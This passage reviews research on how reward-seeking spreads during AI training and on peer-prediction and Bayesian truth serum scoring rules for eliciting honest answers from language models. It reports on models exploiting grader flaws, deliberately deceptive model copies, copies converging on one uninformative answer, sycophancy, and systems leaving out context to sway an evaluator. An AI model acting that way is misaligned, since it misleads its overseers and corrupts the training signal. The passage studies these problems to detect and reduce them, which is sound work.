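Under the formula, rare behaviours spread slowly because few answers show them and can be rewarded for them, and a behaviour that never occurs can't spread at all. If the advantage stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts in 10%.

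A behaviour can also become more common during training without contributing to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a case where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but some actions also had an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the better actions tended to have it and rarer when the worse ones did. Remarks about the grader could become more frequent in the same way, because careful answers tend to contain them. A rise in such remarks is therefore weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a rise in the belief gap, which measures what the model does.

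### Why varied training may matter

Developers train current models in many environments, each with its own kind of task and grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, a post with a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A likely reason is that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, as Højmark and colleagues point out, while a more specialised skill helps in only a few.

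The formula from the *Beam* report can illustrate the idea. Suppose a skill that is useful in only one environment starts in 10% of the answers there, a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts in 1% of answers everywhere, and both have the same advantage over other answers. If training uses only that one environment, the skill reaches half of the answers about eight times sooner than the strategy. If the same amount of training is spread over 100 environments, the skill gets a hundredth of the practice, while the strategy gets all of it and reaches half of the answers about 12 times sooner than the skill. The strategy spreads faster than the skill once there are more than about eight environments.

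Halving the general strategy's starting share roughly doubles the number of environments it needs. The toy model in *Physics of RL* showed a similar trade-off, in which reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. Both calculations leave out a lot. The one above assumes that a strategy learned in one environment transfers fully to all the others, and that the two behaviours don't compete for the same answers.

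The o3 results fit the hypothesis but don't test it. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late stages of one run, and a test would need to compare runs of equal length that differ in how varied their tasks are.

Variety also helps every other general strategy. Careful reading, arithmetic and trying to do what the developers intended are all useful in many environments. When a grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a model that follows their intentions earns as much as a reward-seeker, so g is zero and training favors neither. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes that a model can anticipate. With varied training, a model that learns to look for such mistakes in one environment can exploit them in others.

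Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also reduce reward-seeking's advantage without repairing every grader. One method, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit a flaw in the grader. A model motivated to follow instructions can then get as much reward from the flaw as a reward-seeker does, although Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that models trained this way can still misbehave in other situations.

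## Scoring rules that pay for information instead of agreement

When nobody can check the answers, a grader can still compare them with each other, but scoring them by agreement rewards learners for guessing the popular answer. Economists have designed scoring rules that use the same comparisons but, under certain assumptions, make honest reporting the best way to earn a high score.

### Why agreement rewards the popular answer

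*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which customers rate a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. If the quality is high, 85% of customers have a good experience, and if it is low, 45% do.

A customer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably low quality. But the next customer still has a 53.6% chance of a good experience. If the website pays customers for matching the next rating, the first customer does better by reporting a good experience. Every customer has the same incentive, so all the ratings will be good and buyers will learn nothing from them. As in Keynes's beauty contest, a customer's own judgement matters only as a clue to what others will say.

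### Scoring what a report predicts

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues propose, collects the same ratings but scores them differently. The system's operator converts each rating into a probability that another customer will report a good experience. The rating's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator assigned to what the other customer actually reports.

| Report | Probability that the next report is good | Score if it is good | Score if it is bad |
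|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 71.2% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | 53.6% | −0.62 | −0.77 |

If the next customer is honest, the customer with the bad experience has an expected score of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.76 for claiming a good one. Honesty scores higher because it leads the operator to use the probability that the customer would have calculated. The customer doesn't need to do this arithmetic, but does need to trust the operator to do it properly.

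The operator can add a constant to the payments to make them positive, or scale them up to make careful work worthwhile, without changing which report pays best. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, by contrast, paying more for agreement makes the reports less honest.

The method has two demanding requirements: the operator must know how likely each kind of product and each experience is, and the customers must agree with those figures. Economists call these shared starting beliefs a common prior. A website with a long history of ratings could estimate the figures, but a panel judging an unusual research proposal probably couldn't.

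The customers also mustn't have other information about what the next person will say. If an economist on a grant panel has a good idea of what the panel's computer scientists will like, the economist can gain by shading the report towards their view. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no scoring function can separate a yes-man's own finding from what the yes-man knows about the boss. They suggest asking about each kind of information separately, for example by having panel members rate a proposal from the perspective of each discipline.

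### Answers that are more common than expected

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the operator to know the prior. Respondents answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer it. Each answer then earns an information score:

ln(actual frequency / predicted frequency)

The predicted frequency is the geometric mean of the respondents' predictions. A second score rewards respondents for predicting the frequencies accurately.

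Suppose 60% of respondents answer yes, but everyone expected 75% to. A yes answer scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, and a no answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Although most people said yes, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer because 40% gave it and respondents expected only 25% to.

Rewarding "surprisingly popular" answers, those more common than respondents predicted, doesn't simply reward people for picking the less common answer, because they have to answer before they know the frequencies, and their own opinion is evidence about those frequencies. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) explain this with a biased coin in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. The coin comes up "yes" either 60% or 90% of the time, and each respondent tosses it once in private. If both biases are equally likely beforehand, someone who gets a yes should expect 78% of the others to have got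 one too, and someone who gets a no should expect 66%. If the coin is the 60% one, the average prediction for "yes" is about 73%, but only about 60% of respondents get a yes. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, which correctly points to the 60% coin.

If the operator paid for agreement, the person with a no would report a yes, because anyone else is still more likely to have a yes. Under the information score, if the group is large and everyone else is honest, the same person can expect 0.17 for reporting the no and −0.12 for a false yes. Someone with a yes can expect 0.02 for reporting it and −0.33 for a false no.

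### Testing surprisingly popular answers

In their experiments, Prelec and colleagues used the idea to choose the best answer from a group rather than to pay people. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most respondents wrongly said yes, probably because it is a large and historic city. They expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no presumably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. Fewer people said yes than the group had predicted, so the rule selected "no".

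Giving more weight to confident respondents didn't correct the majority, because both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly, because two questions can produce identical votes and confidence but have different right answers.

They compared the rule with majority voting on 490 items. Three groups of people answered questions about the 50 state capitals, and another group answered 80 general knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople each estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted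 a roughly even split, so the two methods usually chose the same answer.

On the items where people also stated their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though chance could explain that difference.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its average voter, as it was with the art prices. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare and so leans towards a low price, and a vote counts this shared belief once per person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive.

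### When everyone gives the same report

Honest reporting is an equilibrium under these scoring rules, so nobody gains by changing only their own report. But there may be other equilibria. In ordinary peer prediction, these include everyone reporting the same thing whatever they observed, and honesty is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*).

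The product ratings have this problem. If all customers always report a good experience, each scores −0.34, while honest customers average −0.63. A customer who honestly reports a bad experience when everyone else always reports a good one scores −0.62, so nobody gains by being the only one to report it. Miller and colleagues suggest taking each customer's payment from another's, so that they can't all gain from colluding, and choosing whom to compare only after everyone has reported. Neither change gives a customer a reason to be honest when everyone else always reports a good experience.

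The Bayesian truth serum handles this case better. If everyone answers yes and predicts that everyone will, the information score is ln(1/1), or zero. However, a group whose members all report the opposite of what they believe scores as high as an honest group. The operator sees only answers and predictions, and can't tell that "yes" and "no" have swapped meanings. The serum also needs many respondents, because a single answer noticeably changes the frequencies in a small group.

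Later mechanisms fix some of these problems but have requirements of their own:

- A modification of peer prediction by Kong and colleagues can generally make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. The original method it modifies requires the operator to know the prior.
- The Disagreement Mechanism in Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, doesn't need the prior. Honesty pays more than any other rule that everyone might follow, apart from rules that swap the answers' meanings. It requires at least six respondents.
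- The robust Bayesian truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes (2012) works with as few as three people, but only for questions with two possible answers. Later work removed that restriction.
- Scoring each person over several questions can rule out swapped meanings, but the operator then needs several comparable questions.

Uninformative agreement is a bigger risk with language models than with customers, because copies of a model can all give the same answer without communicating, as they did when they learned to answer 1 to every problem.

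### Weak models that score stronger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, usually with a page or more of reasoning. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read earns

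ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

The score is an average over all the other answers. The expert only has to predict text, which even a small language model can do, and doesn't have to judge whether anything is correct.

In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. Four copies of the model wrote these answers, one of them with instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

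Truthful answers also usually scored higher than deceptive ones when the researchers used the scores only for evaluation. The table shows how often an honest model outscored a copy of itself that was told to deceive.

| Expert | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 80.4% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.2% | 80.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 44.3% | 70.2% |
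| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 74.1% | 76.7% |

Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction resists deception better as the models become larger relative to the expert, while direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. They suggest that a weak expert can't predict the other answer on its own, so it depends more on the answer it is given, which widens the gap between a helpful answer and a misleading one. The table fits this explanation only loosely, since the largest expert did well and the 3-billion-parameter one did badly.

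Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. Scores from the 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Direct judging by a model of that size reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics but 0.02 in the humanities. Peer prediction therefore seems most useful for reasoning tasks where no strong, trustworthy judge exists.

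The researchers also varied how many of four Llama models were deceptive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the models were deceptive. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers still scored higher when the models were evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. For each model, the mathematical guarantee assumes that the others are honest, so it doesn't cover a group that lies together.

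Rewarding an AI system simply for changing its evaluator's beliefs creates a different problem. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) describe an evaluator who gives an event a 10% chance. A persuasive claim raises this to 40%, but the same claim with some important context raises it only to 20%. If the reward is the change in the logarithm of the probability, the claim scores 1.39 alone and 0.69 with the context, so the system does better by leaving the context out. They propose letting the evaluator get more information about a claim before deciding what it was worth, though they call their current version for training AI imperfect.

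### A truth serum against sycophancy

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward, with repeated answers from a single model in place of a crowd's. SmolLM3-3B answered each true-or-false question 64 times after reading a user's opinion. Each time, it also predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The 64 answers and predictions determined the rewards, so training didn't require knowing the correct answers.

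The idea is that an honest answer reflects what the model believes, so it is evidence of what the model's other answers will be, while a sycophantic answer follows the user whatever the model believes. If the predictions allow for some sycophancy, an answer that just repeats the user's view is, on average, no more common than predicted.

After training, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that use correct answers did about as well with much less computing. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once.

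The reason for the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. A related rule that doesn't ask for predictions also worked, but two versions of the robust truth serum did not. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under all of these rules. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the improvement comes from paying more for rarer answers, not from the guarantee of honesty.

The reward also doesn't prevent collapse. If all 64 answers and predictions agree, every answer earns zero and the reward no longer changes the model, as also happens when a majority vote is unanimous. Before that point, an answer can earn a positive reward if it spreads faster than the predictions adjust. Two runs collapsed, including one in which the researchers had removed the reward for accurate predictions.

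### Mistakes that models share

Scoring rules of this kind reward a model for honestly reporting what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. If several models share a false belief, they can all report it honestly and still confirm each other's mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Asking one model repeatedly can also produce the same mistake each time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three further answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

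Peer prediction can reward such a mistake. Suppose the expert gives a 30% chance that another model will answer 12, which is wrong. Reading 12 from the model being scored raises this estimate to 60%, and reading the correct answer, 15, lowers it to 20%. If the other model answers 12, the wrong answer scores ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, and the correct one scores ln(0.2/0.3), or −0.41. As Qiu and colleagues point out, a model that knows the right answer may also know which mistake the others will make. But it gets credit for this only if its answer helps the expert predict the mistake.

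The surprisingly popular rule can overturn a wrong majority if the correct answer is more common than predicted, as in the Philadelphia example. In the test on Colombian law, on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, so there was often a correct minority to find. But if only one of 15 models gives the correct answer, that answer is surprisingly popular only if its average predicted share was below about 7%.

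When every model gives the same wrong answer, comparing answers can't reveal the mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found six such cases among 198 science problems and set two aside. In the other four, all in chemistry or physics, the models shared a convention or assumption that didn't fit the problem, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole.
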